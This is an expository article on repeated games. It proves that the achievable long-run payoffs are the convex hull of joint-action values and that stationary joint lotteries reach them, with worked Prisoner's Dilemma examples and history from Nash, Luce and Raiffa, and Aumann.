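# Achievable Payoffs in Repeated Games: The Convex Hull of Joint-Action Values and the Stationary Policies That Reach It

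## Stage games, long-run payoffs and convex hulls

In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision round after round. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, calls repeated games economists' basic model of long-run relationships. Economists use them to study collusion among firms, informal insurance and the credibility of governments, among other things. Most of that work concerns equilibrium, meaning what self-interested players can sustain over time when each of them would gain today by breaking an agreement. A simpler question, which comes first, is which combinations of long-run payoffs the players can produce at all, leaving motives aside, and how complex their behaviour has to be to produce them.

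Every combination of long-run payoffs the players can achieve is a weighted average of their payoffs in single rounds, and they can always achieve it by drawing a new joint action from one fixed lottery in each round. Stating this exactly requires a few definitions.

### The stage game and an example

The stage game is the game that the players repeat. It has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's actions. The players choose at the same time. A joint action consists of one action from each player, so if two players each have the actions C and D, there are four joint actions: (C,C), (C,D), (D,C) and (D,D), with player 1's action first. The joint-action value g(a) is the list of payoffs, one per player, that the joint action a gives.

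Payoffs may be random. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019) studies games in which each joint action generates rewards from a fixed distribution that the players do not know. The joint-action value is then the expected reward. If (C,C) gives a player 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, its value to that player is 0.8, and over a long run this is as good as a certain 0.8 each round. Wolitzky likewise treats the payoff table of a game with noisy outcomes as a table of expectations. Expected rewards can stand in for random ones because the distribution for each joint action stays the same from round to round, unlike in a game where overfishing this year shrinks next year's catch.

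Tossou and colleagues illustrate their work with the following game, which will serve as the running example.

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 1.8 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 1.8, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting. The game is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma because D gives each player a higher payoff than C whatever the other does, yet both do better at (C,C) than at (D,D). It is slightly asymmetric, since a player who cooperates alone gets 0.1 if they are player 1 but 0 if they are player 2.

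### Histories, strategies and stationary policies

A history is the record of all joint actions so far. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, gives the example (C,C), (C,D), (C,C), (D,D), which is one of the 256 possible histories after four rounds of a game like this one. A strategy is a rule that gives a player's action, possibly a random one, after every history. Two examples are "play C in the first round and afterwards copy the other player's last action" (tit-for-tat) and "play C until the other player has played D once, then play D for ever". Slantchev adds that a strategy can depend on other players' past actions but not on the probabilities with which they chose them, because nobody sees those probabilities.

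In the first three rounds, a player may have to act after any of 21 histories (one in the first round, four in the second, sixteen in the third). With two actions available each time, that makes 2²¹, or about two million, non-random strategies for those three rounds alone.

Stationary policies are a tiny part of this space. Under a stationary joint policy, the players draw from the same probability distribution over joint actions in every round, whatever has happened before. In the example game, three numbers fully describe such a policy, because the probabilities of (C,C), (C,D) and (D,C) determine the probability of (D,D). Under a stationary independent policy, each player also uses the same probabilities in every round but randomises independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the players' separate probabilities. Two numbers describe this policy in the example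 game, the probability that player 1 plays C and the probability that player 2 does.

Correlating the players' actions can raise both of their expected payoffs. If each player tosses a private coin to choose between C and D, each of the four joint actions comes up a quarter of the time, and the expected payoffs are 0.75 for player 1 and 0.725 for player 2. If both players instead watch a single coin, and play (C,D) on heads and (D,C) on tails, each still plays C half the time, but they never cooperate or defect together, and the expected payoffs rise to 0.95 and 0.9.

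The shared coin is a public signal, a random event that all players observe and can use to coordinate. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, models it as a number between 0 and 1 that a device draws uniformly and independently in each period. Tossou and colleagues call the resulting behaviour a correlated policy, and they need it because players who randomise separately cannot reach the payoffs they want. Without a signal, players in a repeated game can instead alternate, playing (C,D) in odd rounds and (D,C) in even ones. This policy is not stationary, because the actions depend on the round, but in the long run it gives both joint actions the same frequency as the coin does.

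### Two ways to value an endless stream

In a repeated game with no last round, each player receives an infinite sequence of payoffs, and there are two usual ways to reduce it to one number.

One is the long-run average. Take the mean payoff over the first T rounds and let T grow:

lim (1/T) · [g(a₁) + g(a₂) + … + g(a_T)] as T → ∞.

Under this criterion, no finite stretch of play affects the payoff. For example, a thousand rounds of (D,D) followed by (C,C) forever has a long-run average of 0.8.

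The limit of the running averages need not exist, as Osborne (2018) warns in *Microeconomic Theory II*. Suppose the players alternate between stretches of (C,D) and stretches of (D,C), each as long as all the play before it. The share of rounds spent on (C,D) then swings forever between about one third and about two thirds. Tossou and colleagues handle this by taking the limit superior, the highest level the running average keeps returning to. But taking it separately for each player can combine averages that occur at different times. Player 1's running average peaks near 1.23 at the end of each (D,C) stretch, while Player 2's peaks near 1.2 at the end of each (C,D) stretch. The pair (1.23, 1.2) adds up to more than 2.4, although no joint action pays the two players more than 1.9 in total. It is therefore safer to speak of a long-run average only where the running averages converge, and the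 hull result needs that proviso.

The other criterion is discounting. A payoff one round later counts for δ times as much, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1, and the stream is worth

g(a₁) + δ g(a₂) + δ² g(a₃) + …

This sum always exists when payoffs are bounded, but its size is hard to read. Cooperating for ever in the example game gives a sum of 8 when δ is 0.9 and a sum of 80 when δ is 0.99, although the player gets 0.8 in every round in both cases. The remedy is to multiply by 1−δ. Slantchev has the short derivation. Let z = 1 + δ + δ² + …; then δz is the same series without its first term, so z − δz = 1 and z = 1/(1−δ). A constant payoff of c therefore adds up to c/(1−δ), and the factor 1−δ turns this back into c. The result is the discounted average,

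(1−δ) Σ δᵗ⁻¹ g(aₜ), with t running from 1 upwards,

and it measures the repeated game in the units of a single round.

For the hull, it is more useful to see the discounted average as a weighted average of the payoffs in the separate rounds. The weights are (1−δ), (1−δ)δ, (1−δ)δ² and so on, which are positive and add up to one. With δ = 0.9, the first round has weight 0.1, the second 0.09, and the first ten together about 0.65. Adding up the weights of the rounds in which the players choose a given joint action gives its frequency, just as counting rounds does under the long-run average.

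Under discounting, order matters because early rounds weigh more. If the players alternate between (C,D) and (D,C), starting with (C,D), the odd rounds carry a total weight of 1/(1+δ). For δ = 0.9 this weight is about 0.526, and the payoffs are about 0.905 and 0.947 instead of the undiscounted 0.95 and 0.9. For δ = 0.99 the payoffs are about 0.946 and 0.905, much closer to the undiscounted values.

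### The hull of the example game

A convex combination of some points is a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that sum to one. A convex combination of joint-action values is Σ λ(a) g(a), where g(a) is the value of the joint action a and λ(a) is its weight. The convex hull of the points is the set of all their convex combinations. For points on a flat surface, it is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around pins at those points, including the band itself. Some of the points are corners of this region, and others may lie inside it.

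In the example game, (C,D) gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of (0.1, 1.8), (D,C) gives (1.8, 0), (D,D) gives (0.3, 0.3) and (C,C) gives (0.8, 0.8). The convex hull of these points is the triangle with corners (C,D), (D,C) and (D,D). Mutual cooperation lies inside the triangle, because on the edge from (C,D) to (D,C), player 2 gets about 1.06 when player 1 gets 0.8.

The midpoint of that edge is (0.95, 0.9), the long-run payoffs from alternating evenly between (C,D) and (D,C). Both players get more from taking turns exploiting each other than from always cooperating.

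Whether alternating between (C,D) and (D,C) beats mutual cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. In the version Osborne uses, each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the lone cooperator gets 0. Alternating gives each player an average of 2, which is worse than cooperating, and (C,C) is a corner of the hull. Osborne then raises the lone defector's payoff from 4 to 7. Each player still ranks the four joint actions in the same order, so a single round poses the same problem as before, but alternating now averages 3.5 and patient players prefer it to cooperating.

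Because (C,C) lies inside the triangle, the players can get its payoffs in more than one way. They can cooperate in every round, or they can use a lottery that never picks (C,C) and puts a weight of 90/219 on (C,D), 85/219 on (D,C) and 44/219 on (D,D), or roughly 41, 39 and 20 percent. The lottery also gives each player an expected payoff of exactly 0.8. So a point in the hull may not determine how the players act.

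Payoffs on the long edge are harder to reach. A lottery has the expected payoff (0.95, 0.9) only if it puts all its weight on (C,D) and (D,C), since any weight on the other two joint actions moves the average off the edge and into the triangle. Players who randomise independently cannot do this, because if each sometimes plays C and sometimes D, they will sometimes both play C or both play D. Stationary independent policies therefore reach only the two ends of the long edge. Manea makes the same observation about the battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want to meet but prefer different places.

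### The theorem, and what it leaves out

The achievable set is the set of payoff vectors that the players' strategies can produce in the repeated game. By the theorem, if players repeat a finite stage game forever and all weight the rounds in the same way, the achievable set is the convex hull of the joint-action values, and some stationary joint policy reaches each point in it.

Every point in the hull is achievable, because the weights that place it there are non-negative and sum to one, so the players can use them as the probabilities of a lottery over joint actions. Conversely, no plan reaches a payoff outside the hull, even though there are two million plans for three rounds and endlessly many for a longer game. Ray's *Repeated Games* (2006) treats this converse as obvious, and it nearly is when the players share a discount factor, because any discounted average is a weighted average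 of joint-action values. Economists usually call the hull the set of feasible payoffs, and some of them build the result into the definition. For Wolitzky, a payoff vector is feasible if it is the expected value of some distribution over joint actions, possibly a correlated one.

A payoff vector can be feasible even if a player has no reason to accept it. The corner (1.8, 0) belongs to the hull, and the players reach it if player 1 always defects and player 2 always cooperates, but player 2 could get at least 0.3 in every round by playing D. Economists therefore restrict the hull before making predictions. Wolitzky keeps the payoff vectors that are also individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same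 hull and keeps only the points that give every player strictly more than that player's worst Nash equilibrium of the stage game, where a Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own action. In the example game both thresholds are 0.3 for each player. The point (0.95, 0.9) is well above them, but it still requires player 1 to accept 0.1 in every other round when switching to D would immediately give 0.3. The hull also does not determine which point the players would choose if they could bind themselves. They would have to bargain over it, because moving along the long edge towards (D,C) raises player 1's payoff and lowers player 2's.

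## Joint randomisation in cooperative game theory, 1944 to the 1960s

The lottery over joint actions comes from cooperative game theory, which studies players who can talk before a game and make binding agreements. Early theorists wanted to know which payoffs two people could get by cooperating fully in a single play. The set of these payoffs is guaranteed to be convex only if the players can randomise together.

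### From side payments to lotteries

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started the field with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Most of their theory had little need for lotteries because it allowed side payments. When players can transfer payoff like money, only the total matters. In the example game the largest total is 1.9, at (C,D). If the players choose (C,D) and player 2 hands over 0.85, each gets 0.95. They can split the 1.9 in any other way, so the outer boundary of what they can get is a straight line. The point (0.95, 0.95) lies outside the convex hull, where player 2 gets at most 0.9 when player 1 gets 0.95. The hull theorem therefore assumes that players cannot transfer payoffs to each other.

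Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, dealt with two people who may have no money to pay each other with. Nash starts from what a person expects to happen, which may be certain or a matter of odds. Someone who knows that a coin toss tomorrow will bring either a Buick or a Cadillac holds a half-Buick, half-Cadillac "anticipation". Under Nash's assumptions about preferences, a number u(A) measures how much a person wants an anticipation A, and a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise is worth

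p·u(A) + (1−p)·u(B).

Nash then plots the two people's numbers for everything they could agree on and assumes that the resulting set of points is convex, because the pair can reach any point on the line between two available points by agreeing on a lottery with suitable odds. A fair bargain may therefore be a lottery that decides who gains. Nash recommends the point where the product of the two people's gains is largest, and convexity guarantees that there is only one.

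In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects. In the recommended bargain, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. This bargain needs no lottery, but there are only 512 ways to divide nine objects between two people, so almost all points in Nash's polygon of possible gains are averages that only a lottery can produce.

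Joint randomisation achieves the average of the payoffs only if each player values a lottery at its expected payoff. This would fail if payoffs were sums of money and a player preferred a certain 1 to an even chance of 0 or 2. Repeated games also require the assumption that players care about the sum or average of their payoffs over the rounds. Luce and Raiffa adopt this second assumption in *Games and Decisions* (1957) and admit that nothing in utility theory justifies it. The hull theorem makes both assumptions.

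Nash's convex region soon became standard. Tesfatsion wrote in *Pure Strategy Nash Bargaining Solutions* (1975) that since Nash's paper theorists had generally assumed that bargainers can correlate their strategies by random devices. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to players who threaten each other. As Luce and Raiffa retell the model, each player commits to a threat, an ordinary strategy that the player randomises alone. Knowing both threats, each player then names the payoff they want. If some joint lottery can deliver both demands, the players get what they asked for. Otherwise they carry out their separately randomised threats.

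Luce and Raiffa wrote R for the set of payoff pairs that players can reach by randomising separately, and R′ for the set they can reach with what they called joint randomised strategies. R′ is therefore the hull. They called the points in R′ where neither player can gain without the other losing, and where both get at least what they can secure alone, the negotiation set. In the example game it is the part of the long edge from about (0.3, 1.59) to (1.52, 0.3). Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that mathematics could not narrow the outcome further. Luce and Raiffa would not even predict that real bargainers end up in the negotiation set, since talks can fail and players may carry out threats that hurt both.

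Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, extended joint randomisation to any number of players. Any group of players, called a coalition, can correlate its members' actions. Aumann identifies the set H of payoffs that all the players can reach together as the convex hull of the joint-action values. The core is the part of H that no coalition can improve on for all its members by acting alone. Aumann proves that the core stays the same if one first discards the payoffs that give some player less than they can secure alone, those that everyone could improve on, or both. The proof depends on H having flat sides and finitely many corners, as it always does in a finite game. With infinitely many actions, H can be rounded and the result can fail.

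### What separate randomisation misses

How much smaller R is than R′ depends on the game. Suppose two players each choose A or B. The payoffs are (1, 0) if both choose A, (0, 1) if both choose B, and (0, 0) if their choices differ. The hull is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which has area 1/2.

Let player 1 choose A with probability p and let player 2 independently choose A with probability q. Their expected payoffs are

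x = pq and y = (1−p)(1−q).

The square root of the product of two non-negative numbers is never more than their average. Hence √x is at most (p+q)/2 and √y is at most (2−p−q)/2. Adding these gives

√x + √y ≤ 1.

The players can also reach every pair of non-negative payoffs that satisfies this inequality. They need probabilities p and q whose product is x and whose sum, from multiplying out the formula for y, is 1+x−y. These are the roots of t² − (1+x−y)t + x = 0, which are real when 1+x−y ≥ 2√x. This is the same as y ≤ (1−√x)², which the inequality guarantees. The roots lie between 0 and 1 because p and q have a non-negative sum and product, and so do 1−p and 1−q.

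The boundary curve y = (1−√x)² bends inwards between the two outer corners of the triangle. The area under it is the integral of 1 − 2√x + x from 0 to 1, which is 1 − 4/3 + 1/2 = 1/6, so separate randomisation reaches one third of the hull. It cannot reach (1/2, 1/2), because reachable points satisfy √x + √y ≤ 1 and √(1/2) + √(1/2) is about 1.41. The best equal payoffs it can produce are 1/4 each, when both players toss private coins, whereas one shared coin gives them 1/2 each.

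The battle of the sexes is the same game with the payoffs rescaled and shifted. In Luce and Raiffa's version, a couple choose between a prize fight and a ballet. They get (2, 1) if both go to the fight, (1, 2) if both go to the ballet, and −1 each if they go to different places. Tossing a coin to decide where to go together gives each an expected payoff of 3/2, compared with at most 1/4 each if they randomise separately and get equal payoffs. Luce and Raiffa expected that a couple who faced this choice repeatedly would settle into alternating.

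In some games, separate randomisation can reach the whole hull. Suppose instead that (A,A) gives (1, 0), (A,B) gives (0, 1), and player 1's action B always gives (0, 0). The four values and the hull are the same as before. Player 1 can now play A for certain while player 2 tosses a private coin, which gives an expected payoff of (1/2, 1/2). By varying p and q, the players can reach every point in the triangle.

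When an edge of a two-player game's hull has joint-action values only at its ends, players who randomise separately can reach every point on it if the joint actions at the ends differ in only one player's action. If both players' actions differ, the players can reach only the ends, as on the long edge of the example game.

The other two edges of the example game pass the test, because only player 1's action changes from (C,D) to (D,D) and only player 2's changes from (D,C) to (D,D). But all the payoffs that the players cannot jointly improve on lie on the long edge. Players who randomise separately can still do slightly better than with mutual cooperation. If each independently plays C with probability 5/6, they get about 0.83 and 0.81.

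Each corner of the hull is the value of a single joint action, so the players can reach it by choosing that action. *The Payoff Region of a Strategic Game and Its Extreme Points* (2017) proves that every corner is also an extreme point of the smaller region that players can reach by randomising separately, using a definition of extreme point that it extends to non-convex sets. Any points the players lose by randomising separately therefore lie between the corners. Stationary policies can reach every point of the hull in every game only if the players randomise jointly.

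### From a target to a lottery

Finding a stationary joint policy for a given payoff vector means finding the weights on the joint actions. For each player, one equation sets the weighted average of that player's payoffs equal to the player's target payoff. One more equation requires the weights to add up to one, and none of them may be negative.

The lottery that reaches (0.8, 0.8) in the example game without ever using (C,C) comes from equations of this kind. Let a, b and c be the weights on (C,D), (D,C) and (D,D). The equations are

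0.1a + 1.8b + 0.3c = 0.8 (player 1),

1.8a + 0.3c = 0.8 (player 2),

a + b + c = 1.

Substituting c = 1 − a − b turns the players' equations into −0.2a + 1.5b = 0.5 and 1.5a − 0.3b = 0.5. Player 2's equation gives b = 5a − 5/3. Substituting this into player 1's equation gives 7.3a = 3, so a = 30/73, b = 85/219 and c = 44/219.

The same calculation shows when a target cannot be reached. For (1, 1), the equations give c = −26/219. The weights on a triangle's three corners are unique, and a lottery cannot have a negative weight, so (1, 1) is outside the hull.

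If the players can also use (C,C), there are four unknown probabilities and three equations, and infinitely many lotteries reach any target inside the triangle. For (0.8, 0.8), they can mix (C,C) with the lottery just found in any proportion. Each lottery over the four joint actions can be pictured as a point in a tetrahedron with one joint action at each corner. Computing expected payoffs flattens the tetrahedron into a triangle with (C,C) in its interior, so many lotteries give the same payoffs.

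In a game with n players, a lottery over at most n+1 joint actions can reach any point in the hull, even if the game has thousands of joint actions. This follows from a theorem of the mathematician Constantin Carathéodory. Suppose a lottery puts positive weight on more than n+1 joint actions. Only n+1 quantities must stay constant, the n expected payoffs and the total weight, so weight can be moved between joint actions without changing any payoff. Moving it further in the same direction eventually brings some joint action's weight to zero, and that joint action can be dropped. Repeating this leaves at most n+1.

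If each player in the example game tosses a private fair coin to choose an action, each joint action has a weight of 1/4 and the payoffs are 0.75 and 0.725. Moving weight from (C,C) to (C,D), (D,C) and (D,D) in the proportions 90 : 85 : 44, or back in the same proportions, leaves both payoffs unchanged. When (C,C) reaches zero, the other weights are about 35, 35 and 30 percent. Moving weight back to (C,C) instead removes (C,D) first, which leaves 86 percent on (C,C), 13 percent on (D,D) and 1 percent on (D,C).

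Two joint actions are enough to reach any point on an edge of a two-player hull, because an edge has only one dimension. To give both players the same payoff on the long edge, the weight w on (C,D) must satisfy 0.1w + 1.8(1−w) = 1.8w, so w = 18/35 and each player gets 162/175, or about 0.926. The general formula for mixing two joint actions in Tossou and colleagues also gives 18/35, but the payoff they print for this point, 23/25, is slightly too low.

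### Where the players get a common lottery

The players can implement the weights with a public signal, here a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For the target (0.8, 0.8), they agree on (C,D) if the number is below 0.411, (D,C) if it is between 0.411 and 0.799, and (D,D) if it is higher. Player 1 therefore plays C only when the number is below 0.411, and player 2 plays C only when it is in the middle range.

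Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, doubt that players can generally count on a signal fine enough to produce every payoff in the hull. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found a substitute for such a signal, the jointly controlled lottery, which *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) defines as a public randomisation device that the players generate themselves to coordinate.

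For a lottery with even odds, each player privately tosses a fair coin to pick 0 or 1, and they reveal their numbers at the same moment. Equal numbers count as heads and different numbers as tails. If player 1 cheats by picking 1 with some other probability r while player 2 follows the rules, player 2's number still matches player 1's half the time, whichever number player 1 picks. The probability of heads is therefore r/2 + (1−r)/2 = 1/2 for every r. The same argument applies if only player 2 cheats.

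If player 2 picks 1 with probability s and player 1 with probability r, the probability of heads is

1/2 + 2(r − 1/2)(s − 1/2).

The odds change only if both players depart from 1/2. With r = 0.6 and s = 0.7, heads comes up 54 percent of the time.

Players can produce other odds just by using a larger range of numbers. For the weights 90/219, 85/219 and 44/219, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 218 with equal probabilities. They add their numbers and subtract 219 if the sum is 219 or more. A result from 0 to 89 means (C,D), one from 90 to 174 means (D,C), and the rest mean (D,D). Whatever player 1 picks, each of player 2's 219 numbers leads to a different result, so all results are equally likely as long as player 2 picks each number with equal probability.

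Players who can reveal only one of two things at a time may need several draws. To choose among three joint actions with equal probability, they can run the coin lottery twice, assign one joint action to each of heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads, and start again after tails-tails. *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (2018) describes such procedures generally as a finite set of outcomes, a stopping rule that depends only on the draws so far, and a function from those draws to an outcome.

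Neither player may see the other's number before choosing their own, because a player who did could pick the outcome. Over a computer network, where nobody can ensure that two messages arrive at the same moment, cryptographers have the players commit to their numbers before revealing them. *Tyche* (2024) describes a protocol for two-party lotteries in which each party publishes a commitment to a random bit, like a sealed envelope, and both then open their commitments. The party that opens last already knows the result and might refuse to open after losing, so a party that does not open forfeits the lottery. A party that follows the protocol wins at least half the time, whatever the other does.

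Jointly controlled lotteries usually require the players to communicate, and Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that for competing firms this may violate antitrust law. Alternation and other fixed schedules of actions need no lottery.

### What correlation adds when players can refuse

Cooperative theory assumes that agreements are binding, so players carry out their part of the joint action drawn even when it is bad for them. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) studies what joint randomisation can add without that assumption. It uses correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a joint action from a distribution that the players know and tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. The payoffs of correlated equilibria form a convex set inside the hull.

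One example is a version of a game that Aumann used. Each of two players is either soft or tough. If both are soft they get 3 each, and if both are tough they get nothing. If only one is tough, that player gets 4 and the soft player gets 1. In one Nash equilibrium each player tosses a private coin, and the payoffs are 2 each. If a mediator instead draws with equal odds from the three joint actions in which at least one player is soft, and tells each player only their own action, the payoffs are 8/3 each. A player who hears "tough" knows that the other is soft, and prefers 4 to 3. A player who hears "soft" faces a soft or a tough opponent with equal odds, and would get an average of 2 from playing either soft or tough.

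In this game, correlation adds nothing to the payoffs the players can reach. The hull has the four corners (0, 0), (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4), and only one player's action changes along each edge, so separate randomisation covers the whole hull. If each player were independently soft about 77 percent of the time, they would also get 8/3 each, but either player could then get about 3.09 by being tough and only 2.54 by being soft. The mediator therefore helps only with incentives, and the players still get less than the 3 each they would get under a binding agreement to be soft.

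Rudov and colleagues prove that in generic games (all but a negligible set of payoff tables), correlation can raise the players' total payoff above that of any Nash equilibrium in which three or more players randomise. The payoffs of such an equilibrium are never a corner of the set of correlated equilibrium payoffs.

The argument uses a count much like the one behind Carathéodory's theorem. If k players each mix two actions, 2ᵏ joint actions have positive probability, while the incentive conditions and the total probability impose only 2k+1 equations. With three players there are eight probabilities and seven equations, so probability can be shifted in some direction, or in the opposite one, without giving any player a reason to disobey. The equilibrium is therefore an average of two other correlated equilibria. The same kind of count limits how many joint actions a mediator's lottery needs.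 For ten players with two actions each, any corner of the set of correlated equilibria uses at most 21 of the 1,024 joint actions. If the players can make binding agreements, so that only the payoffs matter, Carathéodory's theorem lowers the limit to 11.

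## Repeated play and the proof that the hull is exact, from 1959

Cooperative theory used joint lotteries for games played once under binding agreements. In 1959 Aumann asked what players can achieve when they play the same game repeatedly and nobody enforces their agreements. His paper, *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (reprinted in a 2025 collection), defined the repeated game precisely, which was necessary to prove which payoffs repetition makes possible.

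### Aumann's supergame

In the supergame of a game G, each play is an infinite sequence of plays of G. Each player's payoff is the limit of their average payoff, if that limit exists. Luce and Raiffa had discussed repeated play in 1957, but Sorin (2023), in *Aumann and Game Theory*, credits Aumann with the first formal definition, which covers the strategies, the probabilities they give to each course of play, and the payoffs.

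Aumann used the supergame to connect cooperative theory with the behaviour of players who are free to break agreements. In a strong equilibrium, no coalition can change its members' strategies in a way that benefits all of them while everyone else keeps their strategies. Aumann proved that the strong equilibrium payoffs of the supergame are exactly the "acceptable" payoffs of G. A payoff vector is acceptable if, for every coalition, the remaining players have a strategy that stops its members from all getting more, however the coalition responds. In the 1961 paper on the core, Aumann showed that these payoffs form a version of the core. Players can therefore reach outcomes of cooperative theory without a contract, because the others can punish a coalition in later rounds if it abandons the plan.

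Any such argument needs a plan that produces the agreed payoffs. The 1959 proof uses a stationary joint policy, in which the players in every round use the same correlated strategy, whose expected payoff is the target. In *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, Aumann (1960) looked for plans without any randomness, in games where players move in turn and see all earlier moves.

One example in that paper shows why players might want to randomise even when they don't need to hide their choices. Player 1 can end the game at once with payoffs of (2, 1), or let player 2 choose between (6, 0) and (0, 6). Both players prefer an expected payoff of (3, 3) to (2, 1), and player 2 can provide it by tossing a coin. The coin is there to produce a payoff missing from the table, not to keep the opponent from predicting the choice as in matching pennies, so player 2 could just as well announce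 in advance that the two choices will alternate.

Aumann also proved that in every game of perfect information, players who randomise separately can reach all the payoffs that a joint lottery can reach. This result does not cover the example game with C and D, because its players move simultaneously.

### Every point in the hull is achievable

Any target v in the hull is a weighted average of joint-action payoffs, v = Σ λ(a) g(a). If the players draw each joint action a with probability λ(a) in every round, their expected payoff in each round is v, whatever happened before. The expected mean over any T rounds and the expected discounted average are therefore also v.

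By the law of large numbers, the share of rounds in which a comes up tends to λ(a) with probability one, so the running average of the payoffs tends to v, which is also the expected payoff in each round. The convergence is fairly slow. With the lottery that reaches (0.8, 0.8) without using (C,C), player 1's payoff in a single round has a standard deviation of about 0.8. For the average over T rounds, the standard deviation is about 0.8/√T, which is 0.08 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 10,000.

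Discounted payoffs stay random no matter how long the players continue, because the early rounds never lose their weight. If a single round's payoff has standard deviation s, the discounted average has standard deviation s·√((1−δ)/(1+δ)). For player 1 in this lottery, that is about 0.18 when δ = 0.9 and 0.06 when δ = 0.99. Under discounting, the players therefore achieve v only in expectation.

### No strategy leaves the hull

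Now let the players use any strategies. Their actions may depend on the whole history, the round number, private coins and public signals. Before play starts, these strategies determine the probability Pₜ(a) that the players choose joint action a in round t. This probability is the sum, over all possible histories of the first t−1 rounds, of the probability of the history times the probability that the strategies choose a after it.

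The expected payoff in round t is Σ Pₜ(a) g(a), summed over the joint actions. Let wₜ be the weight of round t in the players' evaluation. With a common discount factor, wₜ is (1−δ)δᵗ⁻¹. For a game of T rounds, it is 1/T for each of them. In both cases the weights add up to one, and the payoff of the whole game is

Σₜ wₜ Σₐ Pₜ(a) g(a) = Σₐ [Σₜ wₜ Pₜ(a)] g(a).

The two sides contain the same terms, grouped by round on the left and by joint action on the right. Regrouping leaves this infinite sum unchanged because the payoffs are bounded and the weights have a finite sum. The expression in brackets, written μ(a), is the action frequency of a, which is the share of the total weight that falls on rounds in which the players choose a.

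The frequencies μ(a) are non-negative and add up to one, because the probabilities Pₜ(a) do so in each round and the weights wₜ do so over the rounds. The payoff Σ μ(a) g(a) is therefore a convex combination of joint-action values, so it lies in the hull. If the players instead draw a joint action from μ in every round, their expected payoff is also Σ μ(a) g(a), so this stationary joint policy gives the same payoff as the original strategies. The history can affect the payoff only by changing the frequencies.

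For an example, suppose both players cooperate until somebody has defected and then defect for ever. Suppose also that as long as nobody has defected, player 2 gives in to temptation with probability 0.1 in each round. Then round t brings (C,C) with probability 0.9ᵗ, (C,D) with probability 0.1 × 0.9ᵗ⁻¹, and otherwise (D,D). The same strategies give different frequencies under different ways of weighting the rounds:

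| Evaluation | (C,C) | (C,D) | (D,D) | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, δ = 0.9 | 9/19 | 1/19 | 9/19 | 0.526, 0.616 |
| Mean of 10 rounds | 0.586 | 0.065 | 0.349 | 0.580, 0.691 |
| Long-run average | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3, 0.3 |

For δ = 0.9, a lottery with weights 9/19, 1/19 and 9/19 has the same expected payoffs as the original strategies. However, the original players cooperate for nine rounds on average and then never again, while the lottery selects (C,C) nearly half the time throughout the game. A different discount factor requires a different lottery.

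The equivalent stationary policy may have to be a joint one even if the original players never share a signal. Suppose both play tit-for-tat, except that player 2 starts with D, so they alternate between (C,D) and (D,C) forever. With δ = 0.9, the discounted frequencies are 10/19 and 9/19, which no stationary independent policy can produce. The original players coordinate through the history, which both see.

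Many sources treat this half of the theorem as too simple to need a detailed proof. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) derives it from "direct inspection" of the definition of the long-run average. Sorin's *Repeated Games with Complete Information* (1992) proves it in one sentence, noting that each round's payoff lies in a closed convex set, so expectations, averages and limits of these payoffs lie in it too.

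The regrouping depends on all players weighting the rounds in the same way. *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (2023) applies it to games with overlapping generations, in which players retire at different times and newcomers replace them. While the same players are active, the paper replaces any sequence of joint actions with one constant lottery that gives each player the same discounted payoff as the sequence. This does not always work for a period in which somebody retires, because a retiring player and a newcomer weight the same round differently.

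### From finite averages to the long run

For the long-run average, each round has weight zero in the limit, so there is no list of weights wₜ and the argument has to use finite games. The expected mean payoff of the first T rounds is Σ μ_T(a) g(a), where μ_T(a) is the expected share of those rounds in which the players choose a. All these means lie in the hull. If they converge as T grows, their limit also lies in the hull, because the hull of finitely many points includes its boundary.

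The payoffs may converge while the frequencies do not. The players could alternate between ever longer stretches of (C,C) and of the lottery that avoids it. Their average payoffs would tend to 0.8 each, while the share of (C,C) could rise and fall forever. Because the shares are bounded, there is always a sequence of dates along which they all converge. The limiting shares are non-negative and add up to one, so they define a stationary policy, and its payoffs are (0.8, 0.8).

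*Strong and safe Nash equilibrium in some repeated 3-player games* (2017) proves that if the players use only certain joint actions after some round, their running average payoffs get arbitrarily close to the convex hull of those actions' payoffs. In the example game, players who stop using (D,C) after round 1,000 can only reach long-run payoffs in the smaller triangle with corners (C,D), (C,C) and (D,D).

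The proof also needs the game to have finitely many joint actions. For example, if a single player can choose any positive integer n and receives 1 − 1/n, choosing 1 in the first round, 2 in the second and so on gives a long-run average of exactly 1. Every action gives less than 1, so no lottery has an expected payoff of 1. The hull is therefore missing a boundary point that a strategy can reach in the limit by changing actions from round to round.

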